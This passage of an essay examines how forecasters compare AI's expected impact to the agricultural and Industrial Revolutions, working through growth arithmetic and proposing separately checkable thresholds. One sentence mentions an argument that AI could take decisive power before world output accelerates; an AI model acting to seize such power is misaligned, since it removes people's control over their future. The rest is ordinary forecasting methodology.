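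*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, makes a more modest comparison. It predicts that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade, "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution." The prediction covers a set period but, like Hassabis's, doesn't name a quantity.

If the prediction is about output per person, the growth it requires varies widely with the place, period and data series used for the Industrial Revolution. Britain's output per person rose by 29% between 1760 and 1831, and a decade of growth at just over 2.6% a year would exceed that. Exceeding the world's 8.5-fold rise between 1800 and 2000 in a decade would take about 24% a year, and exceeding the 33.5-fold rise in De Long's adjusted series would take 42%. Kokotajlo may not have growth in mind, since he has argued that AI could take decisive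 power before gross world product accelerates. In that case the comparison is about control over the future, and it isn't obvious how much the Industrial Revolution changed that.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI more profound than fire or electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote him and ask what that would mean. Hassabis's version has numbers but no unit, so it is no easier to check.

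### Three ways to repair the comparison

A forecaster could drop the agricultural revolution, as Cotra did when she set her growth threshold and as Muehlhauser's charts do in practice. The evidence about the industrial revolution is much better, and most measures moved in the same direction during it. The forecaster would no longer have to interpret the "or" in "agricultural or industrial revolution", but would still have to choose a measure and an end date.

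Using only the Industrial Revolution as a precedent weakens Davidson's argument that growth may jump again because it has jumped before, since the argument then rests on one case instead of two. Farming also better illustrates some outcomes that worry people about AI. It spread across much of Europe as newcomers displaced the people already living there, and it may have spread even though it made individual lives harder. A forecaster who looks only at industry could easily overlook both possibilities.

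Another option is to treat both revolutions as examples of a loose class, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do with the highest of their three levels. This is often enough in ordinary conversation. A minister who hears that AI might belong with farming and industry can understand, without being given a growth rate, that the speaker expects a much bigger change than the internet brought.

But the class needs a lower boundary. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite Robert Ayres, who counts five technological transformations since 1770. The first was the large-scale use of coal, and the second was steam-powered textile production and railroads. He treats these two together as the first industrial revolution. If they count separately, neither is so much larger than the later spread of electricity and motors. It would help to name the largest event outside the class, for example by saying that AI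 must change more than electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also set aside changes that are extreme but narrow. AI could easily produce such a change, for instance in surveillance.

The remaining choice is to forecast several measures separately instead of saying that AI will match the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster could give one probability that world output grows by 30% in some year before 2060, another that life expectancy passes 100, and another that people do less than half of the paid tasks they did in 2022. Readers could then check each claim, and two forecasters might find that they agree about growth but disagree about health. Separate forecasts can also describe outcomes in which the measures diverge, as they did when farming arrived.

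Separate measures are less memorable, and the thresholds are partly arbitrary. They also miss anything that nobody thought to list. Someone drawing up such a list in 1750 might well have included harvests and the size of armies but not carbon dioxide. For a forecast that money or policy depends on, these drawbacks are probably worth accepting. But anyone who wants a single verdict from the list needs to say in advance how many thresholds AI has to pass. Otherwise passing the easiest one could be enough, as it is when the conditions are joined by "or".
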